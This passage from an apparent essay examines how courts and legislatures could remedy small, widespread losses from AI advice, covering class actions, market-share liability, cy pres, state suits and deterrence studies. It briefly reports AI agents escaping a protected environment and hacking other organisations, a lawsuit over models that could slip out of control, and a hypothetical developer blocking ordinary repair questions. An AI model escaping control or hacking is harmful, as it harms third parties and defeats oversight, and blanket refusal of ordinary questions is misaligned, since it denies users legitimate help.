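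Most of the money goes to people the assistant didn't harm. The 4 million users who would have bought the wrong part anyway get $24 million in total, while the 1 million victims get $6 million, which leaves each victim $24 short of their full loss. This is poor compensation, but the alternatives are to pay nobody or to pay all 5 million users in full.

Rosenberg's *Individual Justice and Collectivizing Risk-Based Claims in Mass-Exposure Cases* (1996) defends collective claims mainly on a different ground, deterrence, and concludes that this is the strongest and perhaps the only justification for suing over exposure to a risk rather than an actual loss. Deterrence also justifies claims by the spare-part users, but it gives no reason to pay the damages to them rather than to the state.

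Gifford (2006) objects that proof of individual causation once helped determine who gets paid and who has to pay. Workers' compensation laws dropped that requirement but set other limits. Courts dropped it in product cases without those limits. The spare-part example has clear limits because only people who used the assistant and bought the wrong part would share the money. In a case like Mobley's against Workday, a court would have to decide whether to include every rejected applicant, even those the software may never have scored.

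The total also depends on an estimate of how many people would have made the mistake anyway. If an expert put that number at 4.2 million instead of 4 million, the 5% error would make the harm appear to be $24 million, which is 20% too low. The problem gets worse as the developer's share of the losses shrinks. If the assistant had caused only 100,000 of the 5 million losses, a 5% error could hide the harm completely or make it look more than three times as large. Such errors matter less for deterrence if they are as likely to be too high as too low, because the developer must decide about testing before it knows which way the estimate will err.

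US courts have been reluctant to award damages this way. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, the Supreme Court rejected a plan, which it called "Trial by Formula", to decide a sample of claims and apply the results to the whole class. *Artificially Intelligent Class Actions* lists due process and the Rules Enabling Act among the legal grounds. That act bars courts from using procedural rules to change people's underlying rights, so a user who would lose alone can't win merely by joining a class.

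A legislature could change the underlying right by entitling each user to damages of p × L. Someone suing alone could then prove a $6 claim with group statistics, and a class could rely on the same statistics, as the workers did in *Tyson Foods*. This would largely remove the causation problem that would otherwise probably prevent certification.

### When nobody can tell which company is responsible

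DES also led to a rule for the reverse problem, in which the victims are known but the company responsible is not. Judith Sindell and Maureen Rogers alleged that they had developed cancer because their mothers took the drug. Many companies had made it, and the women could not find out whose pills their mothers had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that the women could sue companies that together had supplied a substantial share of the market. Under this rule, known as market-share liability, each company would pay in proportion to its share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.

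Justice Richardson objected in his *Sindell* dissent that the women could win substantial damages without proof that any defendant had even probably caused their injuries. Neither side could prove whether a particular company had caused them, so shifting the burden of proof to the companies guaranteed that the women would win on that issue. The best reply is that, over many cases, a company that made 20% of the pills would pay about 20% of the total damages, which is roughly the harm it caused.

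The California Supreme Court held in 1985 that a manufacturer with 10% of the market did not have a substantial share. In 1988 it held that each manufacturer owes only its own share of the damages, so victims receive less than their full loss if some manufacturers are missing from the case.

People who use an AI assistant seldom need this rule, because they usually know which one they used. It could help when AI-written text can't be traced to a model. Suppose three developers' models write 50%, 30% and 20% of a set of repair guides for websites, some guides name the wrong part, and nobody can tell which model wrote which guide. For $30 million in total damages, the developers would pay $15 million, $9 million and $6 million. If nobody could identify the victims either, a court would need Rosenberg's rule to set the total and *Sindell* to divide it.

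Market share was a reasonable measure for DES because the companies' pills were interchangeable, but AI models have different error rates. Suppose two models each wrote half of the guides, but one named the wrong part in 3% of them and the other in 1%. Under equal shares, the developer of the more accurate model would pay $15 million, although its model caused only $7.5 million of the harm. If either developer reduced its model's errors, its payment would also fall by only half of the reduction in total damages. A court could instead divide the damages by each model's share of the errors, but an expert would have to test the models as they were when they wrote the guides.

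### Many books that are each worth nothing alone

Wilf-Townsend illustrates aggregate wrongs with the Minor Authors' Guild, an imaginary group whose members have each written one unsuccessful book. A developer has trained a language model on all the books, which Wilf-Townsend assumes was unlawful. The authors sue for unjust enrichment, which would entitle them to the profit the developer made by using their work. The developer proves that leaving out any one book would not have changed its revenue, but the authors prove that leaving out all of them would have made the model too poor to sell.

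Both sides are right, and better evidence would not help. The spare-part users include 1 million real victims, even if nobody can identify them. In the authors' case, however, no individual book made the difference. Proportional damages fail too, because the chance that any one book produced the profit is zero.

US law has no clear remedy for this, because a class action combines claims that people already have. The authors who bring the case need valid claims of their own, and none has one. Porat and Posner explain in *Aggregation and Law* that courts generally refuse to add up claims that fail separately. Someone with two independent claims, each with a 40% chance of being valid, will usually lose, although there is a 64% chance that at least one is valid. Someone who complains of two wrongs, each too minor for a remedy, will also usually lose, even if the wrongs are serious enough together.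 The Guild's case resembles the second example, except that the wrongs affect different people. Porat and Posner also find many exceptions, such as a doctrine that lets courts combine two weak constitutional claims.

A court might stretch unjust enrichment to cover the Guild, since judges have traditionally applied it flexibly, or a legislature could create a new claim. Either would need a way to divide the money. One way is to use the Shapley value, which is each book's average contribution if the developer added the books one at a time in random order. Suppose the developer used 100,000 such books, needed at least 60,000 of them to make the model good enough to sell, and earned $100 million. The 60,000th book added would make the model saleable, and each book has a one-in-100,000 chance of being in that position, so its average contribution is $1,000. If we instead removed one book from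 the full set, its contribution would look like zero, because the other 99,999 would still be enough.

The authors still could not fairly claim the whole $100 million. The model would also have been worthless without its engineers, its computers and the rest of its training data, and the people who supplied those could make the same argument. Statutory damages avoid this calculation. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* sought them, and the case settled for about $3,000 a book.

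### Money that nobody claims

Even a correct award may not make the developer careful if most of the money goes back to it, which can happen because few people claim small sums. *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), a study of 149 consumer settlements by staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, found a median claim rate of 9%. The average, weighted by the number of people in each settlement, was only 4%. It was about 3% where lawyers sent most notices by email, the obvious way to contact an AI assistant's users.

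If 10% of the spare-part users claim their $6, the claims total $3 million and $27 million is left. Judges in US federal courts have four options for unclaimed money. One is to return it to the defendant, which they should do only in exceptional circumstances. A settlement can have the same effect if the company agrees to pay only the claims that people file.

| Use of the unclaimed $27 million | Developer pays | Each claimant gets | Who else gets money |
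|---|---:|---:|---|
| Return it to the developer | $3 million | $6 | Nobody |
| Share it among the claimants | $30 million | $60 | Nobody |
| Give it to charities | $30 million | $6 | Charities, $27 million |
| Give it to the government | $30 million | $6 | The government, $27 million |

If the unclaimed money returns to the developer, the developer pays $3 million and has no financial reason to spend $10 million on testing. Testing would be cheaper only if more than a third of the users filed claims. The other three options keep the full $30 million deterrent, but sharing the money among the claimants gives them twice what they lost and tempts people who never bought the part to file a claim.

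Automatic payment reaches far more people than requiring them to apply. When the FTC has a list of customers and mails them refunds, 67% cash their cheques, but when people have to apply, only 5% to 20% do. Public Citizen's *Federal Trade Commission issues staff report on class-action notices* points to a similar contrast in class actions, where few people file claims but most cash the cheques they receive. If 67% of the spare-part users cashed a $6 cheque, the developer would pay about $20 million even if it kept the uncashed money, and testing would still cost less. The FTC says that money left over in its own cases usually goes to the US Treasury.

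The developer could also pay users through their accounts. Since its chat logs don't always show who bought the part, it would have to pay some people who lost nothing. Each victim would then get less of the $30 million, but deterrence would not be weaker. Subscription credit would be worse than cash, because it is useless to people who have left the service and may cost the developer less than its face value.

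### Paying charities instead of victims

Courts may send the money to charities when each person's share is tiny, a practice called cy pres. In *In re Google Location History Litigation* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court for the western states, approved a $62 million settlement that pays ordinary class members nothing. The case concerned about 247.7 million people whose movements Google allegedly recorded after they had switched off their location history. An equal split would have given each person about 25 cents before costs.

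The lawyers received $18.6 million, and 21 organisations that work on online privacy shared about $42.6 million. Google also agreed to change its practices. The trial judge's *Order Granting Final Settlement Approval* describes the fund as "non-reversionary", which means none of it can return to Google.

Three class members wanted a claims process instead. They expected 1.5% of the class to apply, which would have given each applicant up to $17. Two of the three appeal judges objected that this would leave out the other 98.5%, that nobody could check who belonged to the class, and that administration could cost up to $8.2 million. Judge Danielle Forrest dissented, arguing that courts should use charities only when they cannot distribute the money. Forrest gave examples of money going to unrelated causes, including a case about overpriced NASCAR souvenirs in which the money went to the Make-a-Wish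 Foundation.

A charity close to the defendant can also weaken deterrence, because a developer that pays $27 million to an organisation it can influence loses less than $27 million. Forrest noted that an earlier settlement with Facebook had set up a charity that one of the company's executives would help run.

The Ninth Circuit compared the Google settlement with two earlier ones in which direct payments would have come to about $1.80 and 22 cents a person. The spare-part users have a better case for direct payment because their fund comes to $6 each. If their lawyers took 30% of it, as the lawyers in the Google case did, each user would still get $4.20.

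### Giving the class a share of the company

A company may not have enough cash to pay damages. Clearview AI scrapes photographs from the web and sells a search engine for faces. People whose photographs it had used brought a class action over their biometric data. The company could not afford a large payment, so the parties agreed in 2023 that the class would receive the value of a 23% stake in the company. *Injury Equity* (Schaack, 2025) calls this a "future stakes settlement" and describes it as a way to recover damages from companies with little cash.

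The class would get its money if Clearview listed on a stock exchange, merged or was sold. A court-appointed official could also sell the class's stake or demand 17% of the company's revenue since the settlement's approval. The class's lawyers valued Clearview at about $225 million in January 2024, which made the stake worth about $51.75 million.

Such a settlement can make a company give up more than it could pay in cash, and the cost to the founders rises with the company's value. But the class also profits if Clearview sells more face searches. The settlement did not require Clearview to stop doing anything, and Public Citizen, which represented two objectors, argued that the deal effectively made class members endorse the conduct they had sued over.

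In *In re Clearview AI*, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted paying the class with a stake in the company because the likely alternative was bankruptcy. But in July 2026 it cancelled the settlement's approval and sent the case back to the trial court because of how the class would divide the money. Illinois residents would get ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. The court thought differences between state laws might justify this, but every class representative who had agreed to the settlement belonged to one of the favoured groups.

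Proportional damages could cause the same conflict among the spare-part users. Those whose chat logs prove their case would want the full $30, which would leave less for everyone else. The two groups would probably need separate representatives and lawyers.

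## Suing on behalf of the public

A class action needs at least one user willing to lead a case with $6 at stake. The alternative is to let a consumer association, a public official or a campaigning nonprofit sue. None of them would first have to find one of the repair assistant's million victims, but what they could win without those victims varies a lot.

### Consumer associations in the European Union

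The EU's Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, requires every member state to let approved bodies sue businesses on behalf of consumers. These bodies can sue only if a business has broken an EU law listed in the directive and the breach harms or may harm consumers' collective interests. The listed laws include those on misleading advertising, unfair contract terms, data protection and defective products.

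An association first needs approval as a "qualified entity". To sue in another member state, it must be a nonprofit, have publicly worked to protect consumers for at least 12 months, and be independent of businesses with a financial interest in the case. Each country sets its own conditions for domestic cases. Governments can also approve public bodies.

The association can then ask for an injunction, for redress, or for both.

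| | Injunction | Redress |
|---|---|---|
| What the court can order | An end to the practice | Compensation, repair, replacement, a lower price or a refund |
| Whether consumers have to join | No | Each country chooses opt-in or opt-out, but people living in another country must opt in |
| Proof that consumers lost money | Not needed | Depends on national law |
| Proof of intent or negligence | Not needed | Depends on national law |

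The injunction suits diffuse harm because the association doesn't have to find even one user who lost $30. It would still have to show that the developer broke a listed law, for example by advertising the assistant as more reliable than it is. The court would then probably stop the advertising, but that would not necessarily make the developer test the product. Redress is harder to get because the directive leaves national rules on proving causation unchanged, and a one-in-five chance of causation will usually be too low.

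The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, is also on the list, so associations can sue over breaches that harm consumers as well as report them to a regulator. But the Act's duties take effect in stages, and the strictest ones, such as those on accuracy and training data, apply only to high-risk systems. A repair assistant is not normally high-risk. Recruitment software is, but job applicants may not count as consumers, whom the directive defines as people acting outside their trade or profession. Software that scores loan applicants is better suited to these lawsuits, because it is high-risk and most of the applicants are consumers.

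Cases like these are hard to finance. The losing side generally pays the winner's costs, and an association can charge only a modest fee to consumers who opt in. Countries may let investors fund redress claims, but must prevent them from steering the case or backing a claim against one of their own competitors. An injunction produces no money to repay an investor. The directive requires governments to make sure that costs don't stop associations from suing, for instance through public funding or lower court fees, but lets them choose how.

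### Collective damages in the Netherlands and the UK

Dutch foundations and associations could sue in the public interest long before the directive. In 2020 a group of them persuaded a court in The Hague to stop SyRI, a system the government used to flag possible welfare fraud. The court held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, and did not require anyone to prove that the system had wrongly flagged them.

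Since January 2020, a Dutch law called WAMCA has also allowed such organisations to claim damages. If several want to bring the same case, the court chooses one to lead it. People living in the Netherlands are included unless they opt out, while people abroad generally have to opt in. The court can set damages for categories of people instead of assessing each person's separately.

An organisation that wants damages must show that it is well run, has enough money and has enough support among the people it represents. The last condition is hard to meet when most victims don't know they were affected. In 2021 an Amsterdam court threw out a case over online tracking that a foundation, The Privacy Collective, had brought against Oracle and Salesforce. Tens of thousands of people had clicked a support button on the foundation's website, but the court thought the clicks revealed too little about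 who they were. An appeal court revived the case in 2024.

The UK Supreme Court was much less receptive to collective damages in *Lloyd v. Google* (2021). Richard Lloyd, a former director of the consumer group Which?, sued on behalf of about 4 million iPhone users, alleging that Google had secretly tracked their browsing in 2011 and 2012. An old English procedure lets one person sue for everybody with the "same interest" without asking them. To make the users' interests the same, Lloyd gave up any claim that depended on individual circumstances and sought an equal sum for each user for losing control of their data. Lloyd's side had suggested £750 each, which would have cost Google about £3 billion.

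The court rejected the claim unanimously. Under the data protection law of the time, people could get compensation only for financial loss or distress, so each user had to prove one or the other. Even if loss of control had counted, the amount would have depended on how much Google had tracked each person, and Lloyd had deliberately left that out of his claim. That left a claim that even someone whom Google had barely tracked could make, and Lord Leggatt, who wrote the judgment, thought it was worth nothing.

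Leggatt accepted that equal sums would be fine if everyone had suffered the same loss, for example because a company had charged them all the same improper fee. The spare-part users would fail this test, since the assistant cost 1 million of them $30 and the others nothing. Paying subscribers might do better by claiming instead that the assistant was worth less than the developer had promised, since that loss could be the same for all of them.

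American users also sued Google over the same kind of tracking, but after 14 years a judge refused to certify their class. In 2013, 37 states and the District of Columbia had already obtained $17 million from Google over the tracking. That is far less than £3 billion, but the states did not have to certify a class.

### What a state attorney general can do

State consumer protection laws let attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states, sue companies for deceiving the public. In California, for example, the attorney general can ask a court to stop the practice and impose a civil penalty for each violation, as the office explained in a complaint against the carmaker Hyundai. Many states can also seek refunds for consumers. In addition, a state can sue as *parens patriae*, the legal guardian of its people, if it has its own interest in their general well-being.

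A state that sues on behalf of the public avoids several of the obstacles that stop users from suing. The state never accepted the developer's terms of service, so the arbitration clause and the class action waiver don't bind it. If it sues in its own courts, the federal rules on standing don't apply. To get a penalty for deceptive advertising, it usually has to prove only that the advertising was likely to mislead people, without showing who lost money.

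Two early AI cases are closer to the spare-part example than the better-known cases about chatbots and suicide are. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software for summarising patients' records and had advertised a severe error rate below one in 100,000, a figure Texas alleged was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing and paid nothing, but agreed to tell customers more about the software's accuracy. In 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million after the state alleged that it had failed to test its lending models for bias. Earnest also denied wrongdoing, but it had to start testing, which the users in the spare-part example also need their developer to do.

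### How states proved a shared injury from tobacco

American smokers spent decades losing lawsuits against cigarette companies, partly because juries blamed them for smoking. In 1994 Mississippi sued the companies for its own loss, the cost of treating poor people with smoking-related illnesses through Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. Other states then filed similar lawsuits.

A state could use statistics more easily than a smoker, because it had paid for all the patients' care. If smoking caused 10% of a state's $1 billion medical bill, the state would have lost $100 million, no matter which patients smoking had made ill. In 1994 Florida passed a law that expressly allowed statistical proof of causation and let courts divide the loss among companies by market share. The state's supreme court upheld most of the law in 1996, but required Florida to identify the patients so that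 the companies could challenge its evidence.

The tobacco companies settled before any jury decided whether the states' statistics were good enough. In 1998 the largest manufacturers agreed to restrict their marketing and pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. The other four states had already settled separately.

Little of the money went towards preventing smoking. The US Government Accountability Office found that between 2000 and 2005 states allocated about 30% of it to health care, 23% to budget shortfalls and only 3.5% to tobacco control. The annual payments also fall when cigarette sales do, so state treasuries benefit if people keep smoking. The companies raised their prices by about 45 cents a pack soon after the settlement, so smokers paid for much of it, though the higher prices also discouraged some people from smoking.

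A claim like Mississippi's would fail against the spare-part developer, because a state loses nothing when its residents buy the wrong part. A state might have a loss of its own if biased recruitment software kept older people out of work and on unemployment benefits. But the state would have to estimate how many of those people would otherwise have found jobs, and employers who reject one applicant normally hire another.

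### Public nuisance and the opioid cases

Governments suing over opioid painkillers relied heavily on the law of public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right everybody shares, such as the right to use a road or breathe clean air. A court can order whoever is responsible to stop and to pay for repairing the damage, which lawyers call abatement.

In 2022 a federal judge in San Francisco held the pharmacy chain Walgreens liable for contributing to the city's opioid crisis. The city showed that Walgreens had filled large numbers of suspicious prescriptions without proper checks, and the judge inferred that many of the pills had ended up on the illegal market. The city won without tracing particular pills to particular overdoses. Oklahoma's supreme court, however, overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021, ruling that nuisance law did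 not cover the marketing and sale of lawful products. An AI developer sued for nuisance would make the same argument.

Drug makers, distributors and pharmacies have agreed to pay more than $50 billion in opioid settlements across the country. The states had learned from the tobacco settlements and limited how the money could be spent. Under the $26 billion settlement with Johnson & Johnson and three distributors, at least 85% of the money must be spent on dealing with the opioid crisis.

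**Bad advice that wastes $30 of each person's money is not a public nuisance, even if it affects 5 million people.** Courts distinguish a right that the public holds in common from private rights that many people hold, and a right not to get bad advice would be private. An AI agent that disabled a city's emergency phone line would be a much better example of a public nuisance.

### Current suits against OpenAI

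On 14 October 2026, eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI in separate state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states coordinated the suits, used the same outside lawyers and shared long passages of text. The states mainly allege that OpenAI advertised its products as safe when they were harmful, especially to children.

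Most of the examples in the states' complaints involve serious harm, such as encouraging violence or suicide. But the states also cite poor tax advice and allege that OpenAI falsely presents ChatGPT as generally trustworthy and reliable. This allegation could apply to small financial losses. Because it concerns what OpenAI told the public, the states may not have to examine millions of conversations. The states want financial penalties. They also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

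Florida sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT. In September it asked the court to bar the company from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The judge had not ruled on the request by mid-November. After Florida made the request, OpenAI told reporters that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The lawsuit may have contributed to the pause, but OpenAI was also under pressure over incidents in which its agents had hacked other organisations.

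### The lawsuit to stop new models

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. The nonprofits are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) starts with an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly protected environment and hacked another company's platform. The nonprofits argue that the companies cannot reliably control their systems and have admitted that the systems could cause a catastrophe.

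California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves over and over again
- building AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
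- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that could slip out of the company's control

The nonprofits also argue that this conduct is a public nuisance.

Under this law, a private organisation can sue only if the practice cost it money or property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from AI. In a 2023 ruling that supports their argument, California's supreme court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association had spent staff time responding to one of Aetna's policies. The companies could reply that The Alliance for Secure AI, as its name suggests, was going to spend its money on AI risks anyway.

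A private organisation can't collect damages or civil penalties under this law, and the nonprofits are asking for two orders instead. One would bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best they had on the day of the complaint. The other would stop them from using AI to autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems, as EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reported.

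Meta declined to comment to Reuters, and the other companies did not immediately respond. Bot Mutiny reported on 13 November that no defendant had filed a response and that it had found no ruling.

Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of risk much more convincing than the case for freezing the capabilities of the five companies' models. One reason is that a company may be able to control a system without fully understanding it, as with aircraft and medicines. A judge might also find it easier to order specific safeguards than a freeze. A freeze would also do little about diffuse harm from existing products. The spare-part developer could keep offering its untested assistant and might be unable to replace it with a better one.

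### Borrowing from environmental law

Smuha would give members of the public a right to go to court over AI's harm to society, even if they had suffered no harm themselves. The proposal is modeled on European environmental law, which treats a clean environment as an interest everyone shares and therefore doesn't rely on injured individuals to protect it.

Under the proposal, an organisation would have to assess an AI system that could harm society before adopting it. The assessment would cover the system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the organisation would have to publish it and, in important cases, invite comments. A public agency would gather independent information about AI's effects, much as the European Environment Agency does for pollution. People would also have rights to information, to take part in decisions and to challenge decisions in court. These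 rights come from the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on the environment.

The right to go to court would cover only some uses of AI. Anyone could challenge a public authority that had adopted an AI system without a proper assessment or consultation, or in breach of the rules on AI. Smuha suggests extending the right to cover private companies whose systems have become part of public life, as social media platforms have. It would clearly cover a welfare office that introduced another SyRI, but probably not the developer of a repair assistant.

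In 2021, Smuha criticised the draft AI Act for giving the public no role in enforcing it. The final version improves on the draft by letting anyone who suspects a breach complain to a national authority, and by requiring public bodies and some companies to assess how certain high-risk systems would affect fundamental rights. Complaining is still much weaker than suing, because the authority may decide not to act.

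Smuha concedes that harm to the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill, and does not examine where the environmental rules have fallen short. The approach would also face a constitutional problem in the United States. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), an environmental case, the Supreme Court held that Congress could not give everyone the right to sue in federal court over a breach of the law. A state could still allow such suits in its own courts.

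### Who chooses the cases and who gets the money

Officials have political reasons to sue over some harms rather than others. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, and the eight states sued OpenAI less than three weeks before the 2026 midterm elections. Their claims may be sound, but a teenager's death attracts far more attention than millions of wrong spare parts, even if the total loss from the parts is larger than the loss in many cases that reach court.

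A developer deciding whether to test its product will consider how likely a state is to sue and win. If there is a one-in-four chance that a state will sue and win $30 million, the developer's expected payment is $7.5 million, which is less than the $10 million cost of testing. At those odds, testing would save the developer money only if the state would win more than $40 million.

Attorneys general with limited budgets can hire private law firms for a share of the winnings, which lets a small office take on a large company. In the tobacco cases, arbitrators awarded about $8 billion to the lawyers who had represented Mississippi, Florida and Texas. But this arrangement favours cases that could bring in a lot of money over those that would only make a developer test its product.

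Even when a state wins, the victims may get nothing. In 2024, Meta, Facebook's parent company, agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over Facebook's use of facial recognition on users' photos, but none of the money was set aside for the people in the photos. Only the attorney general can enforce Texas's biometric privacy law. In Illinois, people can sue under the equivalent law themselves. Facebook settled their class action for $650 million, and about 1.6 million users received roughly $400 each.

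## Checking whether liability makes companies safer

A payment that never reaches the victims, like Meta's $1.4 billion to Texas, may still be worthwhile if it makes companies more careful. Economists have tested whether the threat of having to pay makes doctors, drivers and medical device makers more careful. The results are mixed, and few of them concern small individual losses.

### Comparing states that changed the law with states that did not

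The obvious test is to measure how careful companies were before and after a law changed, but other things change at the same time. Suppose one state starts making developers pay for wrong repair advice, and the repair assistant's error rate there falls from 10% to 6%. Part of that might have happened anyway, because developers keep improving their models. If the rate also fell from 10% to 8% in a neighbouring state that kept its old law, the estimate is

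effect of the law = (6% − 10%) − (8% − 10%) = −2 percentage points

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if, without the new law, the error rate would have fallen by the same amount in both states. Nobody can check that directly, but researchers can see whether the two rates moved together in earlier years.

The method also assumes that the new law had no effect in the neighboring state. If the developer responded by improving the assistant for everyone, the error rate would fall equally in both states and the estimated effect would be zero, even though the law had worked.

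### Doctors and hospitals

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, studied five US states that, between 2003 and 2005, capped malpractice damages for pain, suffering and similar losses. The caps reduced what doctors and hospitals could expect to pay, so if liability deters carelessness, care should have become less safe. They measured safety by how often patients suffered harm that good care usually prevents, such as an infection from a catheter or a surgical sponge left inside the body.

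After the caps, these events became more common relative to the comparison states. Deaths did not, according to Relias Media, a publisher for health professionals. Only five states changed their laws, all within three years, so something else that happened in those states could have affected the result. The measure also comes from hospitals' billing records, where a change in how staff record complications can look like a change in safety.

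An earlier study, *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found a smaller effect. Using hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and health surveys from 1987 to 2008, it estimated that liability plays "at most a modest role" in improving care. It found signs of a larger response when states changed the standard of care doctors had to meet than when they changed the damages doctors had to pay. If the same is true of AI, a clear duty to test an assistant might improve safety more than higher damages for failing to test it.

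Military hospitals allow another comparison, because active-duty members of the US forces who receive careless treatment there cannot sue for damages, but their family members can, and so can anyone treated in a civilian hospital. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compared these groups and also used the closure of base hospitals, which forced patients to get treatment elsewhere. It found suggestive evidence that hospitals spent 5% less on inpatients who could not sue, with no measurable harm to them.

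This suggests that some of the extra care doctors provide for fear of lawsuits is useless. But people on active duty are mostly young and fit, so a small decline in safety would be hard to detect. Military doctors are also unusual because the government pays the damages when a family member wins a lawsuit. And if they take the same care with all patients, including those who can't sue, the comparison would miss part of liability's effect.

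Both results can be true, because liability may prevent some injuries and also lead doctors to order pointless tests. The developer of the repair assistant could likewise respond to lawsuits by testing the assistant, or by adding a warning to every answer and blocking all questions about washing machines.

### Drivers

Under no-fault car insurance, injured people claim from their own insurer, and their right to sue the other driver is limited. Many US states adopted no-fault laws between 1970 and 1998. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) compared road deaths across all 50 states and the District of Columbia over that period and estimated that the reduction in liability raised deaths by about 6%. *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of this work, puts the increase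 at about 10%.

The result is surprising because most no-fault laws still allow lawsuits over deaths and serious injuries, and mainly stop suits over smaller injuries. If the estimate is right, drivers became less careful in general when many modest claims disappeared, which would suggest that modest claims can deter carelessness.

But it may not be right. Most of the states that adopted no-fault did so in the early 1970s, shortly before fuel shortages and a national speed limit changed how people drove. David Loughran of the research organisation RAND had studied the same question in 2001 and found no clear effect on fatal accidents. *On the Road Again*, a later study covering 1982 to 2006, found more road deaths where states had raised the minimum amount of insurance that drivers must buy. That fits the idea that people drive less carefully when someone else pays, but the study did not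 test no-fault laws.

Rubin and Shepherd (2007) point out in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* that less liability could even save lives, because it can make medicines and safety equipment cheaper, so people buy more of them. They found that several limits on lawsuits, including caps on damages for pain and suffering, were associated with fewer accidental deaths, although one other reform was associated with more. Their study excluded car accidents and did not focus on hospitals, so it does not directly contradict Zabinski and Black.

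### Medical implants

Liability can also stop companies from developing products. Around 1990, many patients needed further surgery after their artificial jaw joints failed. The manufacturer went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each joint. DuPont won most of the cases but spent far more on lawyers than it had earned from the Teflon. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling to makers of permanent implants.

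*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) uses this episode to compare patents for implants with patents for other medical devices. Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others. The suppliers' own patents for new plastics did not change significantly, so the harm fell on the companies that depended on the suppliers.

A small company that builds a repair app on a large developer's model is in a similar position. If courts made the developer pay for everything the app got wrong, the developer might stop supplying apps that give advice. But it would lose more by withdrawing than DuPont did, because selling access to its models is a major part of its business, whereas implants were a tiny market for plastics. The number of patents also measures patients' losses imperfectly, since some of the missing implants might have been dangerous.

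The effect seems to be narrower when patients sue the company that made the device. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2026) found that companies introduced fewer new devices in the categories where lawsuits occurred, but not in other categories, and that they patented as much as before. Lawsuits also appeared to lead them to develop safer devices. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether lawsuits make a company's products safer.

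### What the studies imply for small losses from AI

A patient with a sponge left inside them will probably find out and has good reason to sue, unlike the user who wasted $30 on a spare part. Capping damages for a loss that small would change nothing, because hardly anyone claims them now. **Researchers therefore cannot test the effect of liability on such harms by comparing more liability with less.** The evidence from hospitals, roads and implants suggests that companies would respond if such claims became worth bringing, but it does not show how strongly.

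Class actions over small losses are closer to the problem of small, widespread AI harms, but researchers have studied them less. A 1999 ruling by the federal appeals court for the western states created a natural experiment by making it harder for shareholders to bring class actions over misleading company accounts. The accounting researcher Justin Hopkins found that companies in those states then misreported their accounts more often than companies elsewhere. Many shareholders lose little individually, as the spare-part users do. But shareholders and their lawyers can see from a sudden drop in the share price that something is wrong, while users whose part doesn't fit have no similar sign of a problem with the assistant.

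Privacy law provides less rigorous but more relevant evidence. Illinois's biometric privacy law sets fixed damages, and Sony does not sell Aibo, its robot dog that recognises faces, in the state. In 2018 Google released an app feature that matched users' selfies with faces in paintings, but not in Illinois or Texas. Both companies offered these products in other states at the same time, so a general change in technology or public opinion does not explain the difference.

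Companies can therefore respond to claims over tiny losses if the law sets high enough damages. The Texas case suggests that they also respond when only the attorney general can sue. In these examples, though, the companies withdrew a product rather than making it safer, and people in Illinois may have lost a product they would have liked.

Anyone can measure an AI assistant's error rate by asking it questions, whereas researchers who study hospitals have to wait for injuries. Detecting the two-point effect in the invented example would take about 6,100 questions in each state before the law changed and another 6,100 in each afterwards. This assumes independent answers, a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

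It is hard to find a suitable comparison, even though asking the questions is easy. Developers usually give everyone the same model, so any improvement in the answers from a new law in one state would reach every state. A researcher could instead compare developers that face a new kind of liability with others that don't, but there are only a few large ones, and they watch each other closely.

### Lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm

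The best-known AI lawsuits concern severe harm, and companies changed their products after families sued. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its founders and Google, alleging that her 14-year-old son died by suicide because of his conversations with the service's chatbots. The parties have since settled, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

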